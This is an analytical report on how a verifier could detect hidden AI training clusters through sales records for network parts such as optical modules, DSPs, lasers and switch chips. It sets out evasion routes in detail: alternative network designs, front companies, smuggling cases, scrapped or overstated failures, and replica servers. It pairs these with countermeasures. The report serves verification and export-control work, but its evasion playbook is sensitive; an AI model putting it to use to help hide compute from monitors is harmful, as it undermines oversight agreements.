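Huawei and ZTE both design switch chips, but it is less clear how fast their best chips are and how many they can make. 盛科通信 says Huawei uses its chips mainly in its own switches. Adding up the port speeds of a finished switch gives a rough idea of its chip's capacity, though the switch might contain more than one chip. Other switch makers avoid relying on a competitor's chips, but a data-centre owner can buy Huawei's or ZTE's switches. Huawei cannot use TSMC, so its switch chips share China's limited advanced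 manufacturing capacity with its AI chips.

### Networks with fewer modules and switches

Copper cables remove the need for optical modules, but only over very short distances. 裕太微 gives a limit of about 2 metres for unpowered copper at 112 gigabits per lane and 1 metre at 224. Tom's Hardware's *How optical interconnects and silicon photonics emerged as AI's next hot commodity* gives a limit of a metre or two as lanes approach 200 gigabits. A rack is about 2 metres tall, so at the highest speed an unpowered cable may not reach from top to bottom. Powered cables reach further, but they contain retimers or DSPs, which often come from companies that a verifier would already monitor.

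The greater risk is that a builder could keep most of the traffic inside racks. Training software can split the work so that AI chips exchange more data within racks than between them. If the network between racks gave each AI chip 200 gigabits instead of 800, the 5,000-chip site would need 5,000 modules and 30 Tomahawk 6 chips, a quarter of the usual numbers. Some training runs would slow down considerably and others hardly at all. The racks would need internal switch chips or direct links, which sales records for complete racks should reveal.

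Google's TPUs can be connected without packet switches, because each TPU has links to six neighbours and passes on data meant for others. In the fourth generation, 64 TPUs form a 4 × 4 × 4 block with copper links inside. Each of the block's six faces has 16 TPUs, so 96 optical links leave the block, or 1.5 per TPU, which matches TrendForce's estimate. A 5,000-chip site with this design would need about 7,500 optical modules, but no packet-switch chips to connect its AI chips.

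The optical links between blocks run through *optical circuit switches*, which use tiny moving mirrors to send light from one fibre into another. The mirrors take milliseconds to move, which is too slow to direct individual packets, so Google sets up the connections before a job starts. A hidden site could connect the blocks directly with fibre instead, but its staff would then have to recable the network by hand to take a faulty block out of use. Lumentum and Coherent both sell optical circuit switches, so a verifier could monitor those too.

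Direct networks are slower for some work. In a 4,096-chip TPU system arranged as a cube, data sent between the most distant chips crosses 24 links, compared with at most four in a two-tier switched network. Direct networks also require AI chips with built-in links and routing circuits. Someone with 5,000 smuggled Nvidia chips could not easily build a direct network, because Nvidia's chips rely on switch chips to form large groups. A government that designs its own AI chips could design them for direct links.

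### Co-packaged optics

Co-packaged optics hide part of the network from module makers. A two-tier network with 5,000 AI chips has 20,000 modules, with 15,000 in switches and 5,000 in network cards. If the switches used co-packaged optics instead, module makers would see orders for only the 5,000 in network cards.

Co-packaged switches still need lasers and switch chips. 许 writes in *InP短缺将比内存更严峻”！Lumentum、SemiAnalysis警告：光互联成AI新瓶颈* that the more powerful CW lasers these designs require are harder to make. Buyers also lose some freedom to choose suppliers, because the optics come with the switch. SemiAnalysis expects sellers' bargaining power to be one of buyers' main considerations, along with reliability and total cost. Someone building an undeclared cluster could avoid the module makers by buying a co-packaged switch from Nvidia or Broadcom, but would then be ordering from a company that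 knows more about the network.

Chinese versions could weaken that advantage. Gigalight already advertises a 1.6-terabit optical engine that sits near the switch chip, with 16 lanes of 100 gigabits and a reach of 500 metres. Module makers that sold such engines would still have useful records, but their customers would be switch builders instead of data-centre owners.

### Which parts survive each change

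The table compares these designs for a site with 5,000 AI chips. It assumes 800-gigabit modules with eight EMLs each and Tomahawk 6 switch chips, and it leaves out spares and any switch chips inside racks. For co-packaged optics, it uses Nvidia's claim that the switches need a quarter as many lasers.

| Design | Modules | DSPs | Lasers | Switch chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary modules, all links optical | 20,000 | 20,000 | 160,000 | 120 |
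| Linear-drive modules | 20,000 | 0 | 160,000 | 120 |
| Co-packaged optics in the switches | 5,000 | 5,000 | 70,000 | 120 |
| Copper in racks, a quarter of the bandwidth between them | 5,000 | 5,000 | 40,000 | 30 |
| Direct links, as with TPUs | 7,500 | 7,500 | 60,000 | 0 |
| Direct links with linear-drive modules | 7,500 | 0 | 60,000 | 0 |

The last design would be the hardest to build, because the AI chips themselves would have to condition the signals. Every row of the table still includes modules, but if network cards or AI chips also adopted co-packaged optics, the modules would disappear and the lasers would remain. Unfortunately for a verifier, the number of AI chips is hardest to estimate from the number of lasers, and lasers are also the upstream part that a Chinese supplier has the clearest record of selling in volume.

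### A Chinese state programme and a hidden cluster elsewhere

The Chinese government wants domestic suppliers for nearly all of these parts. According to 裕太微, the industry ministry issued a plan in June 2026 that runs to 2028 and calls for work on high-speed optical chips, switch chips, all-optical switches and co-packaged optics. But China still depends heavily on foreign chips. 裕太微 cites market research that valued China's market for high-speed connection chips, including DSPs and switch chips, at about $3.9 billion in 2024, a quarter of the world total, and says Chinese suppliers have an extremely low share. Records from Broadcom and Marvell should therefore cover much of what Chinese clusters already contain, even if they miss more of what China builds later.

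A secret state programme could take the first few hundred thousand good parts, at high prices and despite poor yields, before Chinese firms were able to supply the whole market. Huawei has already built a large system, the CloudMatrix 384, which joins 384 of its own AI chips with optical links and its own switches. In *超节点系列报告一*, 陈 and 李 (2026) list similar tightly connected systems from Alibaba and Sugon, and expect 2026 to be the first year of mass production for Chinese designs. They are stockbroker's analysts recommending the industry, so they may be optimistic about how quickly these systems will spread.

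Advanced manufacturing capacity may be the main limit on such a programme. At the earlier guess of 50 square millimetres each, 20,000 DSPs take up one square metre of silicon. If an AI chip is 800 square millimetres, 5,000 of them take up four square metres. Making the DSPs on the same production lines could take up to a quarter as much capacity as making the AI chips. Linear-drive modules would free that capacity, which gives China a reason to adopt them even if nobody is monitoring DSPs.

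China's government could easily keep such purchases out of any shared register. State-owned groups and the national chip fund hold more than 40 per cent of Centec, for example. Company accounts would give outsiders some warning. Jiyiwei's DSP revenue became public because 裕太微 had to answer the exchange's questions, and Centec's advance payments to suppliers rose from 217 million yuan to 396 million in the first three months of 2026. These figures help show how fast domestic supply is growing, but not where the chips go, and a programme run through unlisted companies would not appear in them.

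Chinese DSPs and lasers matter much less for a hidden cluster outside China. Its owner would buy finished modules and could already choose Eoptolink's linear ones. A cluster of Nvidia's AI chips would also need about 120 fast American switch chips or several hundred Chinese ones. Chinese switches would not appear in Broadcom's records, but they would still have to cross a border, where customs officials could record them.

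The exception would be a foreign buyer who ordered a complete system from Huawei, including the AI chips, switches and optics. Such an order might not appear in the records of Broadcom, Marvell or Lumentum. The verifier would then depend on Huawei, the Chinese government or the country that received the system to report the sale.

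## Evasion by hiding purchases of monitored parts

A builder who needs Broadcom's switch chips or Marvell's DSPs can still try to get them without any record showing who they are for. The builder might buy before monitoring starts, use a front company, or buy from resellers in third countries. The builder might also buy used equipment, or take parts that someone has written off as scrap or ordered for a declared site. There seems to be no public case of anyone diverting DSPs, lasers or optical modules to a hidden AI cluster. The best evidence comes from cases involving AI chips and servers, plus one involving ordinary network equipment. Much of this evidence is prosecutors' allegations, and it covers only schemes that somebody noticed.

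### Buying before monitoring starts

Huawei's stockpiles give an idea of how much a company can put aside before its suppliers cut it off. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Acquired Over 2 Million AI Chip Dies Manufactured by TSMC* (2025) cites a finding by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that Huawei had enough high-bandwidth memory for more than a year of production. AI chips need this memory to work at full speed. Such stockpiles can last for years. According to Particle.news' *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips*, Huawei's Ascend 910C processor contains an older type of memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, though both companies say they stopped selling to Huawei after the American export controls of 2020. Some of this older memory may have reached Huawei later through intermediaries.

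Network parts are much cheaper to stockpile. The 20,000 modules for a site with 5,000 AI chips would cost about $6.4 million and fit in one room. They would slowly go out of date but still work with switches of the same age.

Module makers' old invoices are the records most likely to show a hidden purchase of optical modules, because DSP and laser makers would have seen only routine orders from the module maker. Invoices from before anyone was negotiating an agreement are probably the most reliable, since buyers had no reason to hide purchases then. For later purchases, a verifier would struggle to tell a secret stockpile from the ordinary hoarding that shortages cause. Switch builders' records might help more in that period, because a site needs only about 120 switches and the verifier could ask a buyer to show where each one is.

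### How TSMC's chips reached Huawei

Front companies are harder to spot when they are real businesses. Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, ordered chips from TSMC, which was not allowed to supply Huawei. In 2024 TechInsights, which takes chips apart to study them, opened Huawei's Ascend 910B processor and found a *die* (a piece of silicon cut from a wafer) that TSMC had made. The die matched one that Sophgo had ordered. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei. TechInsights (2025) later confirmed that it had analysed the 910B's dies and packaging.

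Estimates of the number of dies differ. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* quotes the CSIS report, in which government officials put it at more than 2 million, all of which Huawei had by then. Particle.news reports that analysts estimate nearly 3 million. Notebookcheck describes this as enough dies for nearly 3 million chips, which is probably a mistake, because each 910C contains two dies. Even 2 million dies would make up to a million 910Cs, enough for 200 sites with 5,000 AI chips each.

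TSMC is about as concentrated a layer as a monitor could hope for, and it still missed this. If each die measured 600 square millimetres, which is a guess, a wafer would hold about 90 of them, and the 2 million dies would have taken over 20,000 wafers. The 20,000 DSPs for a hidden site would take about 17 wafers. TSMC's records presumably showed the wafers for the 2 million dies, but under the name of a customer that appeared to need them. Having only one company's records to check did not help, because the false information was about what the customer would do with the dies.

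TechInsights made the discovery by opening a finished product, which it could obtain because Huawei sells its processors. The owner of a hidden cluster sells no hardware, so a verifier would be unlikely to obtain one of its modules. Asking Sophgo for a material balance would have offered a better chance of early detection. A designer that had received 2 million large dies would have had to show either the products containing them or the warehouse where they were stored.

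TSMC told the US government about the match, stopped shipping to Huawei's proxies and opened an internal investigation. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department tightened the rules for foundries. Foundries now have to presume that a chip made on an advanced process needs a licence, unless an approved designer ordered it or a trusted company confirms that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors. A 50-square-millimetre DSP would probably have about 10 billion, so the rules are aimed at much bigger chips than those in a module.

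### False end users in the server cases

American prosecutors have described several schemes to send servers with Nvidia's AI chips to China through buyers elsewhere. In the largest, according to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a Supermicro co-founder, a manager in its Taiwan office and a contractor arranged for a Southeast Asian company to buy about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. The buyer claimed to be the final user, but prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth of the servers went to China in about three weeks in spring 2025. At $280,000 a server, roughly the price in another of the cases, that would be about 1,800 servers with 14,500 AI chips.

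According to the indictment, as summarised in *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), Supermicro's compliance staff put holds on shipments and ordered audits as the purchases grew. The defendants allegedly had the holds lifted, arranged for a "friendly" auditor, helped produce false leases to suggest that the buyer had enough data-centre space, and filled warehouses with thousands of non-working replica servers. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that an audit in August 2025 recorded 2,107 servers. Some of the replicas were used again for a Commerce Department inspection that December, with serial-number stickers moved onto them.

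The contractor has pleaded guilty to four counts, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The co-founder has pleaded not guilty, and the manager is still at large. In December 2026 prosecutors also charged a Chinese businessman. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that he allegedly used his own companies to hide orders for Megaspeed, a Singapore company, and for customers in China. In such a case, a verifier who uncovered the front company would still find another intermediary behind it.

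Other, smaller cases used similar methods. In the Operation Gatekeeper case, buyers hid whom they were buying for, the goods carried a made-up brand name, and export papers called AI chips generic computer parts (US Department of Justice, *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*). A Houston company and its owner have pleaded guilty. In a Florida case, the buyer was a property company that had never sold any property, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). In California, the owner of the reseller EarthMade allegedly sent servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore (Kovar, 2026, *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*).

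CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* gives the best account of how a case began. An American reseller tried to buy 232 servers, supposedly for a company in Thailand. The supplier, probably Supermicro, became suspicious because the emails about the order left out the Thai company but copied in a Hong Kong company. Staff at the chip maker, probably Nvidia, also had doubts, and the supplier put the order on hold and returned the deposit. Separately, someone sent the Commerce Department an anonymous tip with screenshots of the emails. Two years later, border officers found the defendants' group chat on a phone.

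| Case | Quantity | Supposed buyer or user | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | $2.5 billion of servers sold, at least $510 million diverted | Southeast Asian company | Not disclosed |
| EarthMade | Over $300 million of servers | Users in permitted countries | Not disclosed |
| Operation Gatekeeper | At least $160 million of AI chips, shipped or attempted | Customers in the US and other permitted countries | Not disclosed |
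| Thai order | 232 servers worth $61.8 million, none delivered | Thai company | Anonymous tip, after which officers searched a phone |
| Florida | 400 AI chips shipped, two later shipments stopped | Property company | Not disclosed |

Nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone found a scheme by adding up sales records. That may only be because investigators don't disclose their methods, or because nobody has tried. Payments look like a promising place to start. For example, EarthMade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies in ten months, and shipping companies don't normally pay for the goods they carry.

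A front company buying network parts would attract less attention than one buying AI chips, because the sums are much smaller. At $280,000 for a server with eight AI chips, 5,000 chips cost about $175 million, and the modules to connect them cost less than 4 per cent of that. The delivery address on the module maker's or reseller's invoice is the record most likely to expose the buyer, since 20,000 fast modules delivered to a property company would look suspicious.

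New licence rules may shift the routes without closing them. EconoTimes reports that the paperwork in the EarthMade case looked valid when the goods left, and that exports to the stated destinations did not need licences then. In November 2026 the Commerce Department announced that exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need licences unless the buyer was headquartered in the United States. Licence applications for AI chips will therefore name more of the final users, but most switches and modules would still ship without a licence.

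### Network equipment resold to Iran

The closest precedent for network parts is a criminal case unrelated to AI. In June 2026 prosecutors accused the head of a Tehran networking company of supplying American network equipment to Iranian customers, including the country's nuclear agency and defence ministry. According to the US Department of Justice's *CEO of Iran Tech Company Arrested on Federal Charge*, he made hundreds of purchases on eBay between 2011 and 2023 and had the goods sent to intermediaries in the United Arab Emirates. He also allegedly used a front company to buy directly from suppliers in Minnesota and Nebraska. Kim (2026), in *Feds Nab Calif. CEO For Allegedly Smuggling Tech To Iran*, names Cisco and Juniper among the makers. The published accounts do not break the equipment down into switches, modules and other devices.

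More than 250 tonnes of equipment allegedly reached Iran between 2014 and 2018. If we guess that a module weighs 150 grams and a large switch 40 kilograms, the modules and switches for a site with 5,000 AI chips would weigh about 8 tonnes. Smuggling on that scale could therefore supply around 30 such sites. Fast modules would be harder to find second-hand in those quantities than ordinary office equipment, at least for now.

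Cisco's and Juniper's records would have been of little use in detecting the eBay purchases, because they would identify only the original buyer, not the person who bought the equipment later. Records from the marketplace, the payment company and the freight company would have been more useful. The public account does not explain what first drew investigators' attention, but IRS criminal investigators took part, and the defendant had never reported an annual income above $20,684 despite building a house for over $10 million.

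### Used equipment, scrap and spares

Upstream monitoring works worst against purchases of used equipment. Buying old modules creates no new orders for DSPs or lasers, so it does not appear in the records of Marvell or Lumentum. The supply of used modules will also grow. TrendForce put shipments of fast modules at 24 million for 2025, and many of those will probably leave service around 2030. If 1 per cent went to unrecorded buyers, those modules could equip 12 hidden sites. The best records of such sales would be the disposal lists of data-centre owners and the purchase books of the brokers who buy from them. Used switches are easier to follow than used modules, because an owner can list a few thousand retired switches by serial number without much work.

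Smugglers have shipped used electronics under false descriptions. Lo reports in *Hong Kong customs seizes HK$50 million of smuggled Malaysia-bound computer goods* that two containers declared as metal materials and cables held new and second-hand computer products. In another operation, Hong Kong Customs used risk assessment to select containers declared as aluminium and citric acid, and found processors and circuit boards inside. Neither account mentions network parts for AI, and there appears to be no published case of someone writing off working modules as scrap.

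A module maker could record good modules as failures and sell them without an invoice. This would be easy to try, since honest makers also scrap thousands of DSPs. The DSP designer's sales figures would show how many chips the maker received, and therefore how many it must claim to have scrapped. A maker that scrapped 4 per cent of its DSPs when similar factories scrapped 2 per cent would be worth a visit. Inspectors would also need to see the scrap and test some of it to confirm that it was broken.

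The owner of a declared cluster can hide purchases in a similar way, by overstating how many modules fail. Suppose that 1 per cent of the modules in the cluster with 131,072 AI chips fail each year, but the owner claims 3 per cent. The difference is about 10,500 modules a year, which after two years is enough for a hidden site with 5,000 AI chips. Module makers are the best source of evidence, because customers normally return faulty modules under warranty. An owner who ordered 15,000 replacements but returned only 5,000 broken modules would have to show the other 10,000.

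### How easily someone could divert each part

Upstream parts are the easiest to carry across a border. The EMLs for a hidden site would take up less wafer area than a sheet of A5 paper. But these parts are also the hardest to use, because a data-centre owner would need a factory that can build loose DSPs and lasers into modules. Huawei could use the TSMC dies because it had a supply chain for turning them into processors.

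| Part | Number for 5,000 AI chips | Size of the consignment | Identification | What the buyer still needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modules | 20,000 | About 3 tonnes | Label and memory, both easy to change | A compatible switch |
| DSPs | 20,000 | 1 square metre of silicon | Difficult once inside a module | A module maker and the DSP's software |
| Lasers | 40,000 to 160,000 | A few wafers' worth at most | Practically impossible one by one | A module maker |
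| Switch chips | 120 | A few cartons | Markings on the chip, or its software | A switch builder and the designer's software |
| Finished switches | 120 | About 5 tonnes | Serial number and software | An operating system, usually supplied |

Dependence on the maker's software helps a verifier somewhat with chips but very little with finished goods. A switch builder needs Broadcom's software and usually its engineers to design a switch around a new chip, so an unknown builder would struggle to use stolen Tomahawk 6 chips. A finished switch comes with its software, and the owner can run it for years without contacting anyone, though without updates. Modules need even less support.

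Monitoring parts instead of modules means asking fewer firms for records, but more sales separate those firms from the final user. Suppose that one sale in twenty leaves a false or missing record. If a module maker sells through one reseller, two sales separate it from the data centre, and an investigator can trace about 90 per cent of its modules (0.95²). A DSP might pass through a distributor, a module maker, another brand and a reseller. With five sales, about 77 per cent of the DSPs would be traceable (0.95⁵). Both shares would be lower for a hidden cluster, because its owner would choose the sellers that keep the worst records.

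### Serial numbers, site checks and matching records

A register of serial numbers would make resale riskier, particularly for switches. If every owner had to report transfers, inspectors could trace a switch found in the wrong building to its last declared owner. But a register is unreliable if inspectors check only labels. In the Supermicro case, it would have shown every server in the right place, because the labels were still there after the servers had gone. Attestation is much harder to fake without the real device, because it relies on a secret key stored inside.

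Even without attestation, inspectors could ask to see the equipment working, by plugging a module into a live switch and checking that it carries data. They need not test many items. If half the equipment in a warehouse were fake, a random sample of ten would miss all the fakes about once in a thousand tries. If only a tenth were fake, a sample of ten would miss them about a third of the time, but a sample of 30 would miss them only 4 per cent of the time. The inspectors should choose the items on the day, and neither the buyer nor the seller should choose the inspectors.

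Stored equipment is a problem because a buyer can truthfully say that the data centre isn't ready. The verifier could then check whether anyone is building one. A server with eight H100s can draw about 10 kilowatts, so the 2,107 servers in the August 2025 audit would have needed about 20 megawatts. The local electricity company would know whether it had agreed to supply that much, and its records are harder for a server buyer to falsify than a lease.

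Matching the records of two layers, such as a module maker's and its DSP supplier's, can catch a company that falsifies its records without the other's help. The method fails when the seller and the buyer cooperate, as the Supermicro defendants and the executives of their Southeast Asian customer allegedly did. Their documents matched because the same people had arranged them. Records kept by outsiders and tips from insiders are more useful in such cases, and a tip can also be cheaper, since the anonymous email in the Thai case probably cost the government less than any audit.

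Network suppliers could provide an independent check on sales of AI chips. By the earlier estimate of four modules per AI chip, a real cluster of 2,107 servers would have needed about 67,000 modules, plus a few hundred switches. If the Southeast Asian company had ordered no such equipment by the time it claimed to own that many servers, a verifier with the module makers' records would have had good reason to inspect the servers. The company could have bought real modules to make the cluster look genuine, for up to $22 million. That is much less than the servers cost, but the company would then have had another large delivery to account for.
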